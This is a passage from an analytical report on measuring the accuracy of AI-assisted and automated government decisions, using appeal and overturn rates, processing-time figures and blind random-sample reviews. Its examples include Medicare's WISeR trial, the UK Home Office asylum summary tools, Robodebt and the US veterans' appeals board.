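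When a contractor refuses advance approval, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with one of the contractor's clinicians. Neither is a formal appeal. According to CMS, the other option is to provide the treatment anyway and bill Medicare. Medicare will then refuse to pay, and the usual appeal rights become available only after that refusal.

Someone must therefore risk the cost of the treatment before anyone can appeal. KFF puts the average Medicare payment for nerve stimulators at $17,200 in 2024, including other services at the same visit. Many doctors and patients will not take that risk, so WISeR could have a very low appeal rate even if many of its refusals were wrong.

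Some people may not have received a decision to challenge. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* reports that CMS wrote to Zyter, its Arizona contractor, on February 27, 2026, after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. CMS also wrote to Virtix Health, its Washington contractor, about complaints of blank or incomplete letters. Zyter replied that its problems were technical and had not affected the clinical reviews, and that it was meeting the programme's deadlines by February 28.

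Decisions can also change without an appeal. The Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites Washington Post figures showing that the contractor in Texas initially approved about 62% of requests. The approval rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the requests that had failed, so more than half of those were eventually approved. These figures come from one state in the first months of the trial, but an evaluator who counted only appeals would miss such changes.

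Some approvals that followed a refusal may not have corrected an error. Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model* attributes most of its refusals to documents that do not yet show that the request meets Medicare's rules. If a doctor then supplies the missing evidence, both the refusal and the later approval may be right. But the contractor has an interest in this explanation, so an evaluator would need to test it by comparing the original and final files.

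WISeR also relies on appeals to restrain its contractors, which earn a share of the money Medicare saves through their refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* says that contractors lose the payment for a refusal if a resubmission or an appeal overturns it. If only 10% of wrong refusals are overturned, contractors keep the payment for the other 90%. CMS also audits decisions, and can pay a contractor less or remove it from the trial if its accuracy is poor. But according to the digital-rights group EFF, which sued to obtain records about the trial, a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%. The financial penalty for wrong refusals is therefore weak unless doctors and patients often get them overturned.

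Patients may also go without treatment because their doctors never request it, which leaves no refusal to appeal. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett of the first six months of the WISeR trial. Compared with other states, use of epidural steroid injections fell by about 15% in the six WISeR states, and use of the other targeted treatments fell by about 20%. WISeR is meant to reduce unnecessary care, so much of this fall may be desirable. But some patients who would have benefited may also have gone without treatment, and those whose doctors never made a request will not be counted in refusal or appeal figures.

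### Overturn rates in Medicare Advantage

More data are available on Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare. In 2024, its insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests for advance approval, 7.7% of the total, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of the refusals they reconsidered.

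The 11.5% appeal rate is a share of refusals. As a share of all decisions, including approvals, the rate was about 0.9%, so an evaluator should check which definition each agency uses before comparing their rates.

The overturn rate of about 80% covers only the refusals that were appealed, so it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. Multiplying it by the appeal rate shows that insurers overturned about 9% of all refusals on appeal. They upheld about 2%, and nobody appealed against the other 88.5%. Even if every appeal reached the right result, anywhere from 9% to 98% of all refusals could have been wrong.

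How far the overturn rate differs from the error rate depends on who appeals. If every appeal reaches the right result, then

$$\frac{\text{refusals overturned}}{\text{refusals upheld}} = \frac{e}{1-e} \times \frac{a_{\text{wrong}}}{a_{\text{right}}}.$$

An overturn rate of 80.7% makes the left-hand side about 4.2. If people were equally likely to appeal against right and wrong refusals, the error rate among refusals would also be 80.7%. It would be about 46% if they were five times as likely to appeal against wrong ones, and about 17% if they were 20 times as likely. The published figures don't show which is closest. Court remands, which send veterans' benefit decisions back to the agency, are hard to interpret for the same reason.

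A falling overturn rate can be misleading too. In the earlier example of 10,000 refusals, the overturn rate starts at 56%, although only 20% of refusals are wrong. Halving the errors reduces it to 36%. But if the number of errors stays the same and vaguer letters from the agency halve the chance of an appeal against a wrong refusal, without affecting appeals against right ones, total appeals fall from 360 to 260 and the overturn rate falls to 38%. A reader could conclude from either figure that the agency had nearly halved its errors.

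Insurers can also overturn a refusal that was reasonable at the time. KFF says a high overturn rate may mean the original requests lacked necessary documents. In that case, the remedy would be a clearer request form rather than a better decision tool, though patients may still have waited longer for care.

The appeal process affects the overturn rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the share of appealed refusals that the largest insurers in three markets overturned in 2025: 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans (public insurance mainly for people with low incomes), and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its own refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general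 has suggested that this encourages insurers to look more carefully at appeals. A higher overturn rate could therefore partly reflect a better appeal process.

The 67% covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers, which refused 12% of them, so it does not necessarily mean that the overturn rate has fallen since 2024. Because insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, these figures also give no appeal rate for 2025.

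### Mass error with few challenges

In Michigan, a computer system called MiDAS produced fraud findings against tens of thousands of unemployed people between 2013 and 2015, often without an official reviewing the case. When the state's unemployment agency later re-examined the fully automated findings, it reversed most of them. Many people had missed the chance to appeal because they did not know they had been accused. The agency had sent questions and notices to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and a failure to reply could count as grounds for a fraud finding. Some people found out only when the agency began taking money from their wages or tax refunds, after the appeal deadline had passed.

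Australians were more likely to know that the government was demanding money, but many had no easy way to see the mistake. The Robodebt scheme compared people's benefit payments with their annual income from tax records, and often assumed that they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Suppose someone claimed benefits for the first half of a year, then found a job and earned A$26,000 in the second half. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while on benefits, and could produce a false debt. To disprove it, people often had to find payslips from several years earlier. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people before it stopped relying on averaging in 2019, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

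Some Australians did appeal and win. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. Relying on it was the fault that made the scheme unlawful. The government generally accepted these rulings in the individual cases without challenging them in a higher forum, but kept using the method on other people. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so others with the same kind of debt could not easily learn about them.

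### Learning from reversals

Appeals are more useful for finding particular faults than for estimating how common errors are. In each reversal, a second decision-maker has examined the case and usually given reasons. If the first official used a tool, an evaluator can check whether the problem began with a wrong input, a misleading score or an omission from a summary, or whether the official misapplied the law independently of the tool.

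Reversal rates can show which kinds of decisions to check first. In traditional Medicare in 2022, 63.9% of appeals over medical equipment and supplies succeeded, compared with 22.2% of appeals over certain outpatient hospital treatments, according to KFF. The health department's inspector general reported in 2026 that Medicare Advantage insurers had overturned nearly all appealed refusals of admission to skilled nursing facilities, and raised concerns about the original decisions. That result cannot show how many unappealed refusals were wrong, but it is a strong reason to check some of them.

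The evaluator should separate reversals based on the original file from those based on new evidence. If an appeal body reaches a different result from the same documents, the first decision was probably wrong or at least debatable. If the result changed because of a new medical report, the evaluator should ask whether the first official had requested it. The 2025 insurance figures do not allow this analysis because, as KFF points out, insurers did not have to report appeal results by type of treatment or give the reasons for them.

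An agency can also measure what happens before an appeal. It can count the decision letters it failed to deliver, check a sample of letters to see whether they explain the actual reason for refusal, and record how many people resubmitted a request or gave up. Interviews with people who did not appeal can show whether they accepted the decision, did not understand it or could not afford to challenge it. If appeals fall after the agency introduces a tool, this information can help show whether people have become less able to challenge its decisions.

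When several reversals have the same cause, the agency should search its records for other cases with that fault. Suppose 50 people win appeals because a tool misread the same type of payslip. If one in ten of those affected appealed, and all of them won, there would be about 500 wrong decisions. The other 450 people would still have wrong decisions on record and may not know it.

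## What faster processing shows

Delay harms people, so agencies have good reason to want faster decisions. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) concludes that long waits put the welfare and life chances of people seeking asylum at risk. The UK government spent £4.0 billion on supporting them in 2024–25, a cost that the auditors attribute to delays and backlogs. A claim may also become more likely to succeed on appeal as time passes. But the auditors found that faster processing had sometimes led to worse decisions, and that fixing one part of the system had moved problems to another. A processing-time figure doesn't show whether either of these has happened, so an evaluator needs to find out how the agency saved the time.

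### Where the time goes

A tool can save time by taking an official to the right page of a long file. If the official still reads and weighs that page, quality should not suffer, and it may improve, because a tired official could have missed the page.

Saving time on reading is riskier. An official who reads a summary instead of a transcript saves time partly by not seeing what the summary leaves out. That does no harm if the missing material is irrelevant, but the official would have to read the transcript to know. A tool that proposes an outcome can also save time on thinking, which is harmless in an obvious case but may mean the official is deferring to the tool in a difficult one.

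The average time per case can also fall without anyone working faster, if an office decides a larger share of simple cases. Suppose simple cases take two hours and complex ones take six. An office that decides 50 of each spends 400 hours, or four hours per case. If it switches to 80 simple cases for every 20 complex ones, the average drops to 2.8 hours, and the same 400 hours produce about 143 decisions instead of 100, but people with complex cases wait longer. Evaluators should rule out such a shift before crediting a tool with higher output, whether in Pakistan's district courts or at the US board that hears veterans' benefit appeals. They can compare times within each type of case and check the age of the cases still open.

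### The Home Office pilots

In 2024 the Home Office tested its interview summariser on asylum casework, along with a search tool that finds and summarises the department's guidance on conditions in applicants' home countries. It ran two eight-week trials of the summariser, both in the same two offices, and one trial of the search tool in two other offices.

| | Summary tool | Policy search tool |
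|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32%) | 37 minutes |

The 32% saving implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without the summary and 49 with it. Caseworkers using the search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision.

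These estimates are rough because caseworkers reported their own times and the Home Office chose offices that were available rather than representative. It also gives no margin of error and does not say that it assigned caseworkers to the groups at random. In the search trial, both groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum. The Home Office does not say whether this was true of the summary trial, so shorter transcripts or simpler claims could account for some of the 23 minutes.

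The trials also did not show that the saved minutes led to more decisions. In the search trial, caseworkers with the tool logged an average of 5.4 cases each, compared with 7.1 for those without it. The logs may be incomplete, so this is not good evidence that the tool slowed people down, but it is a reason not to calculate extra output directly from minutes saved.

It is also unclear what work the caseworkers stopped doing to save time. Ministers say that the summary saves 23 minutes and that caseworkers must still read all the evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, objects that caseworkers would otherwise have spent that time on the transcript, so the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This slightly overstates the case, because some caseworkers used the summary as a refresher, which could have spared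 them a second reading. But the published results do not distinguish time saved on rereading from time saved by skipping pages, so they do not show how much of the saving was safe.

### How the pilots checked quality

Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from both groups using Calibre, the department's system for recording quality assessments. They upheld a similar proportion in each, and none of the faults they recorded related to the tools. The Home Office concluded that the tools did not appear to raise or lower quality.

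The department did not publish the sample size, and even the largest possible sample would have been small. Suppose reviewers had checked all 429 cases logged in the summary trials and found fault with a fifth of the decisions in each group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would still be about plus or minus 9 percentage points. With 50 decisions from each group, it would be about plus or minus 16 points. The check could have revealed a large drop in quality but could easily have missed a moderate one.

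The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied too heavily on the summaries. None thought that a summary had influenced their decision. Interviews are a weak test, because a caseworker who overlooks something missing from a summary cannot report it.

Technical specialists in the pilot also reviewed every summary before caseworkers used it, and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore did not test whether caseworkers would notice a faulty summary. The 23-minute saving also excludes the time the specialists spent checking. The pilot did not measure how much of the saving an agency would lose by keeping this check, or what would happen if it dropped the check and faulty summaries reached caseworkers.

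Even after this filtering, about six of the 26 caseworkers who answered a survey (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries. The Home Office warned that the results were only indicative, that the numbers were too small to test fully for different effects on different groups, and that it would need a larger evaluation after deployment.

### After the rollout

The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and the summary tool followed in April 2026. When an MP asked about accuracy that month, Norris cited the pilots, including the 9% figure.

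Newer figures come from an investigation by the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions. Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that 22% failed the first assessment. The specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample.

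Both percentages are above the pilot's 9%, but the tests differ. In the pilot, specialists removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. After the rollout, as Illingworth points out, a summary failed if it was not useful for getting to know the case or scored poorly on factual consistency. Reviewers also scored whether it left out important facts, but a low score on that could not make it fail. The newer test is therefore more lenient about omissions, the errors a caseworker is least likely to notice without reading the transcript.

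The Open Rights Group estimates that the specialists checked about 0.3% of cases. A random sample of 203 can still give a useful estimate of the failure rate, but with so few cases checked, almost every faulty summary would have reached a caseworker, unlike in the pilot. The search tool gets even less scrutiny. In April, Norris said that specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

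There is little sign so far of faster decisions overall. The Open Rights Group found that the department made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Monthly decisions can fall because fewer people are waiting, and the average time can rise because caseworkers are clearing older cases, so these figures do not show that the tools failed. The queue for an initial decision did halve in the year to June 2026, while appeals rose sharply, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Most of that year came before the summary tool's rollout, so the tool can't account for much of either change.

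As of late October 2026, the Home Office had promised updated evaluations, and the borders inspectorate was considering whether to investigate. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* found no plans for an independent audit.

### Faster and more accurate

Speed and quality can improve together. In *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues tested a tool for reviewing debt cases in which the person being sued does not respond. The company that bought the debt can then ask the court to rule in its favour by default, but California law requires it to document the debt first. Court staff have a few minutes per case to check roughly a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 100 judgments that one court had granted. Four had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and in 37 the company should have had to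 correct its paperwork.

Their assistant uses a language model to recommend whether a case meets each requirement, and it highlights the supporting passages in the original documents. To create an answer key for measuring accuracy, law students labelled 200 cases under guidelines that a lawyer-led team had written with court experts. Three students labelled each case independently, and the researchers treated the majority answer as correct. They used 20 of the cases to develop the assistant and kept 180 for testing.

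They then randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. Each had 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases, with a limit of 10 minutes per case. The analysis compared 217 case reviews from each group. On average, students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate per requirement, a relative gain of 5.6%, and took 12.6 seconds less, a saving of 25.9%. Over the seven requirements, the time saved is about a minute and a half per case.

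| Requirement | Accuracy without and with the assistant | Time saved | Share of defects found without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and whether the company sued in time | 78%, 88% | 33% | 91%, 97% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86%, 94% | 30% | 82%, 76% |
| Debtor's address | 86%, 91% | 31% | 75%, 67% |
| Amount requested matches the original complaint | 90%, 90% | 23% | 58%, 95% |

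The largest time savings were mostly on requirements that involve searching many pages for a particular fact. Reviewers can check a highlighted date in seconds but might need minutes to find it themselves. The Home Office's summaries were harder to check because, in the pilot, they did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. Even with references, a caseworker could check the statements in a summary but not whether it left out anything important.

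This is much better evidence about quality than the asylum pilots provide. Worledge and colleagues used random assignment and an answer key, and nobody removed the assistant's mistakes before the students saw them. Students with the assistant did at least as well as the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, so they were probably not just accepting its recommendations.

However, for two requirements the students with the assistant found a smaller share of the defects. Their overall accuracy still rose because they made fewer false objections to valid claims, which outweighed the defects they missed. The differences are only one or two cases, so they may be due to chance. But an evaluator should report missed defects and false objections separately, since a missed defect can leave someone paying a debt that the company never proved.

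The time limit may also have affected the comparison. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirements as satisfied. This was usually correct, because most requirements in most cases were satisfied, but it would have missed some defects. If students without the assistant ran out of time more often, the rule would have inflated their overall accuracy and made them look worse at finding defects.

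It is uncertain whether the gains would last in a real court. The students were new to the task, while court staff may have handled hundreds of cases. Staff may have as little as four minutes per case, which could make the assistant more useful but leave less time to check its output. A four-hour session is too short to show whether people become careless as they get used to a tool. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court before any permanent deployment.

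### When managers take the time back

Agencies often want to use saved time to set higher targets. Patent examination offers good evidence of what can happen when officials have less time per case, although the evidence doesn't involve an AI tool. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman studied more than a million US applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Examiners spent an average of 19 hours on each application, but each promotion to a higher pay grade cut the time the Patent Office allowed them by about 10–15%.

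The researchers followed the same examiners through their careers and compared promotions that reduced the time allowed for each application with promotions that did not. Applications were generally assigned to examiners at random within each field, so a promotion should not have changed the quality of the applications an examiner received. As the time allowed fell by about half, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and objected less often that an invention was obvious, an objection that takes especially long to prepare.

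Inventors with the extra patents were less likely to win protection from the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application. This suggests that many of the extra approvals were mistakes, rather than the result of experienced examiners no longer making needless objections.

The errors leaned towards approval because US law presumes an application is valid. An examiner who cannot explain why it fails has to grant it. In other systems, time pressure may favour refusal, or whatever the tool recommends. Evaluators should therefore find out which outcome takes the least work to justify, and check whether it becomes more common after the agency raises its targets.

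Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that extra examination time would cost $660 million a year but save more than $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation costs, according to Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship.

### When errors cancel the saving

A simple calculation shows how many extra errors it takes to use up the time that a tool saves. Let $s$ be the minutes saved per case, $r$ the minutes of staff time needed to put an error right, and $\Delta e$ the increase in the error rate. If staff eventually correct every error, the saving disappears when

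$$\Delta e = \frac{s}{r}.$$

Assume that correcting an error takes 300 minutes. With the Home Office's saving of 23 minutes per case, the break-even point, where corrections use up all the time saved, is a rise in the error rate of $23/300$, or about 7.7 percentage points. In 1,000 cases, the tool would save 23,000 minutes, and 77 extra errors would take 23,100 minutes to correct. If each error led to an appeal that took everyone involved 600 minutes in total, the break-even point would be 3.8 points.

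The asylum pilot could not rule out an increase of that size. Even checking every logged case would have left a margin of about 9 points under the assumptions above, so the quality check was too small to show that the summary tool saved any time overall. If a tool reduces errors, as the assistant did in the California study, the agency saves time on corrections as well.

This calculation leaves out uncorrected errors because they take up no staff time. If only one extra error in ten is corrected, the break-even point rises from 7.7 to 77 percentage points. An agency could therefore make a tool look more efficient by making decisions harder to challenge. The calculation also leaves out the harm to the person, who may be sent back to danger or spend years on an appeal. If the agency counted that harm as just 1,200 minutes of staff time per error, and corrected every error, the break-even point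 would fall to about 1.5 points.

Besides saving staff time, faster decisions can shorten people's wait. An evaluator can add this benefit to the staff time saved, but only if people do wait less.

### Time to a correct final decision

The time from the application to a correct final decision, including any appeals and repeat decisions, is a better measure than processing time. An agency does better on it by resolving cases sooner, but not by making quick decisions that someone else has to correct.

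The difference between the time to a first decision and the time to a final one can be large in the asylum system, where appeals were taking about 60 weeks in 2026, according to the Electronic Immigration Network. Around 70,000 people were waiting for an appeal decision, up from 27,000 in April 2024. Suppose a tool cuts the average wait for a first decision from 30 weeks to 26, but the share of cases that go to appeal rises from 30% to 40%. The average time to a final decision would rise from 48 weeks to 50, although the agency could truthfully report that it was deciding cases four weeks faster.

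To measure this, an evaluator should follow everyone who applied in a given month, because an average based only on closed cases leaves out the people who have waited longest. Bancroft's *Thousands of asylum claims unresolved after three years* reports that the National Audit Office tracked 5,000 people who claimed asylum in January 2023 and found that 56% still had no final outcome by September 2025. With so many cases open, the evaluator should report the share of applicants who have a final decision after six months, one year and two years, rather than a single average.

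Agencies may need better records to do this routinely. The National Audit Office found that the Home Office, the courts and local authorities had no shared identifier for following a person through their systems. A final decision can still be wrong, so the agency needs to have someone decide a sample of the cases again to find out how many decisions are correct.

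## Reviewing a random sample of decisions independently

Appeals leave most decisions unexamined. An agency can estimate the error rate across its whole caseload by picking decisions at random and having experienced people decide those cases again. The estimate depends heavily on what the agency counts as an error. One US agency published a misleading accuracy figure even though it had reviewed random samples for years.

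### What counts as a correct decision

An evaluator can judge a decision by any of four standards.

| Standard | What the evaluator checks | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Later event | What happened afterwards, such as a missed court date | Depends partly on luck, and the decision may hide it |
| Legally correct result | Whether the law and the evidence support the outcome | Competent reviewers can disagree |
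| Adequate reasons | Whether the written decision deals with the evidence and explains the outcome | A well-explained decision can be wrong |
| Fair procedure | Whether the person had notice, a chance to respond and an interpreter if needed | A fair hearing can still end in a mistake |

A decision can meet one standard and fail another. For example, an official may be right to refuse a benefit but give reasons that ignore the main medical report.

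Later events are most useful for evaluating bail decisions, because the judge is predicting something that events can test, at least for people the judge releases. They work better for evaluating groups of decisions than single ones. If a judge releases ten people who each have a 10% chance of missing court, at least one of them will probably miss it, and that doesn't make releasing that person a mistake. The evaluator also needs to check whether the decision was legally correct, since a judge can predict correctly and still detain someone on grounds that the law does not allow.

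For benefits, the legally correct result is usually the best standard, because the rules define in some detail who qualifies. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes the five-step US test for disability benefits, which runs from whether the claimant is working to whether they could do any other job. A reviewer can apply the same steps to the same file.

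Later events reveal little about whether an asylum decision was right. Nobody learns what would have happened at home to a person who was granted protection, and people whom the government sends back are hard to trace. An evaluator should therefore ask whether the decision was legally correct on the evidence, and also check the procedure. Much depends on whether the caseworker believes the applicant, and poor language interpreting at the interview can produce a transcript that makes a wrong refusal look right.

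Agencies can review sampled decisions against more than one standard. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, recommends in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) that reviewers assess the facts, the law, fairness, timeliness and consistency. Fair procedure alone is a weak guarantee of accuracy when many people have no lawyer. Engstrom, Marcus and Setzer argue in *The New Due Process* (2027) that due process should also cover how institutions make sure they decide large numbers of cases accurately.

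### The veterans' board and its accuracy rate

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from US veterans against government decisions on benefits, usually disability compensation. A veteran who loses there can appeal to a separate court, which may reverse the decision or, far more often, send it back to the Board for a new decision.

In 1998 the Board set up a quality review programme to measure accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back. Staff attorneys checked a random sample of about 5% of draft decisions. When they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge so that the judge could correct it before the decision went out. For over a decade the Board reported that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. It reported 94% for 2018, when its output rose by 62%.

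Because the Board chose the drafts at random, researchers could treat the programme as an experiment. In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to compare reviewed decisions with unreviewed ones. If reviewers were catching important errors and judges were fixing them, veterans should have appealed against fewer of the reviewed decisions, and the court should have sent fewer back. The researchers found no appreciable effect on either, and their estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely.

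Two of the researchers gave further results in *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, published by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Reviewers found defective explanations one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. When veterans appealed decisions that reviewers had judged free of error, the court reversed or sent back about three-quarters of them.

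Like other overturn rates, the three-quarters figure covers only appealed decisions, which are probably weaker than average, so it is not an error rate for the Board. The Board told auditors in 2023 that veterans appealed fewer than 8% of its decisions. If the court sends back 80% of those, that is only about 6% of all decisions, and nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong. The comparison of explanations is stronger evidence because the reviewers and the court were looking at the same decisions, although the court had lawyers' arguments to help it. The random comparison of reviewed and unreviewed decisions doesn't depend on appealed cases being typical either.

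### Why the reviews changed so little

The researchers blame the programme's two purposes, which were to correct decisions and to produce an accuracy rate that the Board used to defend its performance in Congress. Every error that reviewers recorded helped to correct a decision but lowered that rate. According to SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, the Board was extremely deferential in counting errors. David Ames, a co-author of the study who once ran the review office, said that some of the Board's best attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number". In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the programme served to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy.

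Lenient counting would be enough to explain the lack of effect. If reviewers object to 6% of drafts, and those drafts are no more likely than others to reach court, correcting all of them would reduce the number of cases sent back by only about 6%.

Some of the leniency came from reasonable advice. In 2002 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told the Board that its accuracy figure was too low because it counted faults of format, such as poor grammar, alongside serious mistakes. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) noted that the rate for 2001 would have been 92% without the format errors, instead of the reported 87%. GAO recommended counting only errors that would be expected to lead the court to reverse a decision or send it back. But the reviewers can't have been applying this standard well if the court found six times as many defective explanations.

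The Board argues in its defence that the court usually objects to the explanation rather than the result. Veterans file 7,000–9,000 appeals each year, and the court reverses only one or two dozen decisions outright. Many cases go back to the Board without a judge examining them, because lawyers for the two sides agree that its explanation was inadequate. Some of those veterans will lose again after a better explanation. The court's record is therefore strong evidence that many appealed decisions had inadequate reasons, but much weaker evidence of how many veterans the Board wrongly refused.

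### What auditors found later

In GAO's *VA Disability Benefits*, Curda (2023) testified that the Board's reviewers were still looking only for errors that the Board regarded as "undebatable", and that they could send a judge feedback only if most of the review team and its chief agreed. In fiscal year 2022, they found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts under the newer of the Board's two appeal systems, an accuracy rate of 91.9% against a target of 92%. Over the four years to 2022, the court sent back, at least in part, more than 80% of the cases that veterans appealed to it.

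One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data behind the rate for two of the four years that GAO examined, and it supplied two versions of its error records that did not match. It also did not track whether judges corrected the errors that reviewers pointed out.

The Board has since fixed some of this. According to updates to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board adopted written procedures in December 2024, including certification of the calculation by a second person, and began recording whether judges say they will correct an error. It also renamed the accuracy rate the "quality assurance rate", which describes the measure better. GAO closed the two related recommendations as implemented. Two others were still open as of March 2025, one to study the causes of common errors and of the cases that the court sends back,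 and the other to study how consistently the Board's judges decide.

The Board rejected the recommendation on consistency, arguing that judges must be independent, that they will and should differ in applying the law to individual facts, and that forcing them to agree would be wrong. Curda replied that GAO was asking the Board only to measure differences, because a large difference could show that some judges had misunderstood a rule. GAO has the better argument. The Board is right that variation does not prove error, but an agency that never measures it cannot tell independent judgement from a misreading of the law. The Board's worry would be more justified if managers used the figures to pressure individual judges, which ACUS warns against.

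In May 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would require the Board to explain in its annual report why cases are delayed or sent back, according to Congress Docket's *Board of Veterans Appeals Annual Report Transparency Act of 2025* (2025).

According to MeriTalk, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 94.02% accuracy in processing initial disability claims in 2026, and officials credited automation with making the work faster and more accurate. Initial claims are decided at an earlier stage than the Board's cases and by different staff, so the Board's history does not show that this figure is wrong. But an evaluator should find out who counted the errors and what they were told to count.

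### Deciding cases again without seeing the first answer

The Board's reviewers read a judge's draft and looked for mistakes that nobody could defend. The Home Office's reviewers likewise assessed decisions that caseworkers had already made. A reviewer who starts from a finished decision tends to ask whether it is acceptable, and may be drawn towards it as an official is drawn towards a tool's recommendation.

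The evaluator draws a random sample from all the decisions in a period, including approvals and decisions that nobody appealed. In a blind re-decision, a reviewer then decides each sampled case from the evidence, without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first decision. Targeted samples, such as cases with a known problem, help find faults but can't give an error rate for the whole caseload.

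The evaluator then prepares each file as it stood on the day of the decision. This means removing evidence that arrived later, or the first official will look careless for not knowing about it. The evaluator also removes scores, summaries, highlighted passages, draft letters and appeal results. In an asylum case, the reviewer should get the full interview transcript rather than the machine-written summary, because if the summary omits something, both the reviewer and the first official could miss it. In a bail case, the reviewer needs a recording or transcript of the hearing, but may still lack something the judge saw in court.

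Hiding the tool's output from reviewers does not remove all of its influence. If the tool led the caseworker to ask fewer questions at the interview, the answers to the unasked questions are missing from the file, and the reviewer may reach the same wrong result. Reviewers should also record what evidence the caseworker should have obtained.

Two reviewers decide each case independently and write down their outcome and reasons before talking to each other. If they disagree, they can discuss the case, and if they still disagree, a third reviewer, also blind, decides it. The reviewers need enough time and expertise, and ACUS recommends protecting them from pressure by the people whose work they check. The Board's experience suggests they should also be independent of anyone who benefits from a high accuracy rate.

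The evaluator reveals the recommendation and the first decision only after the reviewers have reached their own answer. Comparing both with that answer shows whether the tool was right and whether the official was right, which an agreement rate can't show. The agency should also reopen cases where it finds a probable error, since someone is living with each result.

### How many cases to review

If the expected error rate is $p$ and the evaluator wants a margin of error of $m$ with 95% confidence, the number of cases needed is about

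$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

If the error rate is 10%, estimating it with a margin of error of 3 percentage points takes a sample of 384 cases. A margin of 5 points takes about 138 cases and a margin of 2 points about 864. The size of the caseload hardly matters unless it is small, so 384 cases would be enough for an agency that makes 20,000 decisions a year or one that makes a million. If two reviewers each spend three hours on every file, they will need about 2,300 hours in total, plus time to resolve their disagreements.

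That sample is too small to estimate error rates precisely for small groups or to detect small changes over time. A nationality that makes up a tenth of the caseload would contribute about 38 cases, with a margin of nearly 10 points. If an agency reviewed 384 decisions from before it introduced a tool and 384 from after, the margin for the difference in error rates would be about 4 points, so the agency could easily miss a rise from 10% to 13%.

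A simple random sample will also contain few overrides if officials rarely depart from the tool. Evaluators can solve this by stratifying, which means sampling followed and overridden recommendations separately. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and officials override the tool in 5% of them. A simple random sample of 384 would include about 19 overrides, too few to give a useful error rate for them. The evaluator could instead review 300 cases where officials followed the tool and 200 where they overrode it.

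| | Followed | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions in the caseload | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Decisions reviewed | 300 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions found | 24 | 60 |
| Error rate | 8% | 30% |

Reviewers have found 84 errors in 500 cases, or 16.8%, but that is not the agency's error rate, because the sample contains far too many overrides. Each group has to count in proportion to its share of the caseload:

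$$0.95 \times 8\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 9.1\%.$$

The margin of error on this estimate is about 3 points. The 30% figure for overrides doesn't by itself mean that officials override badly, since overrides may be concentrated in the hardest cases.

If a tool only writes summaries, the evaluator could instead stratify the sample by whether the official granted or refused the claim and whether the official used the summary.

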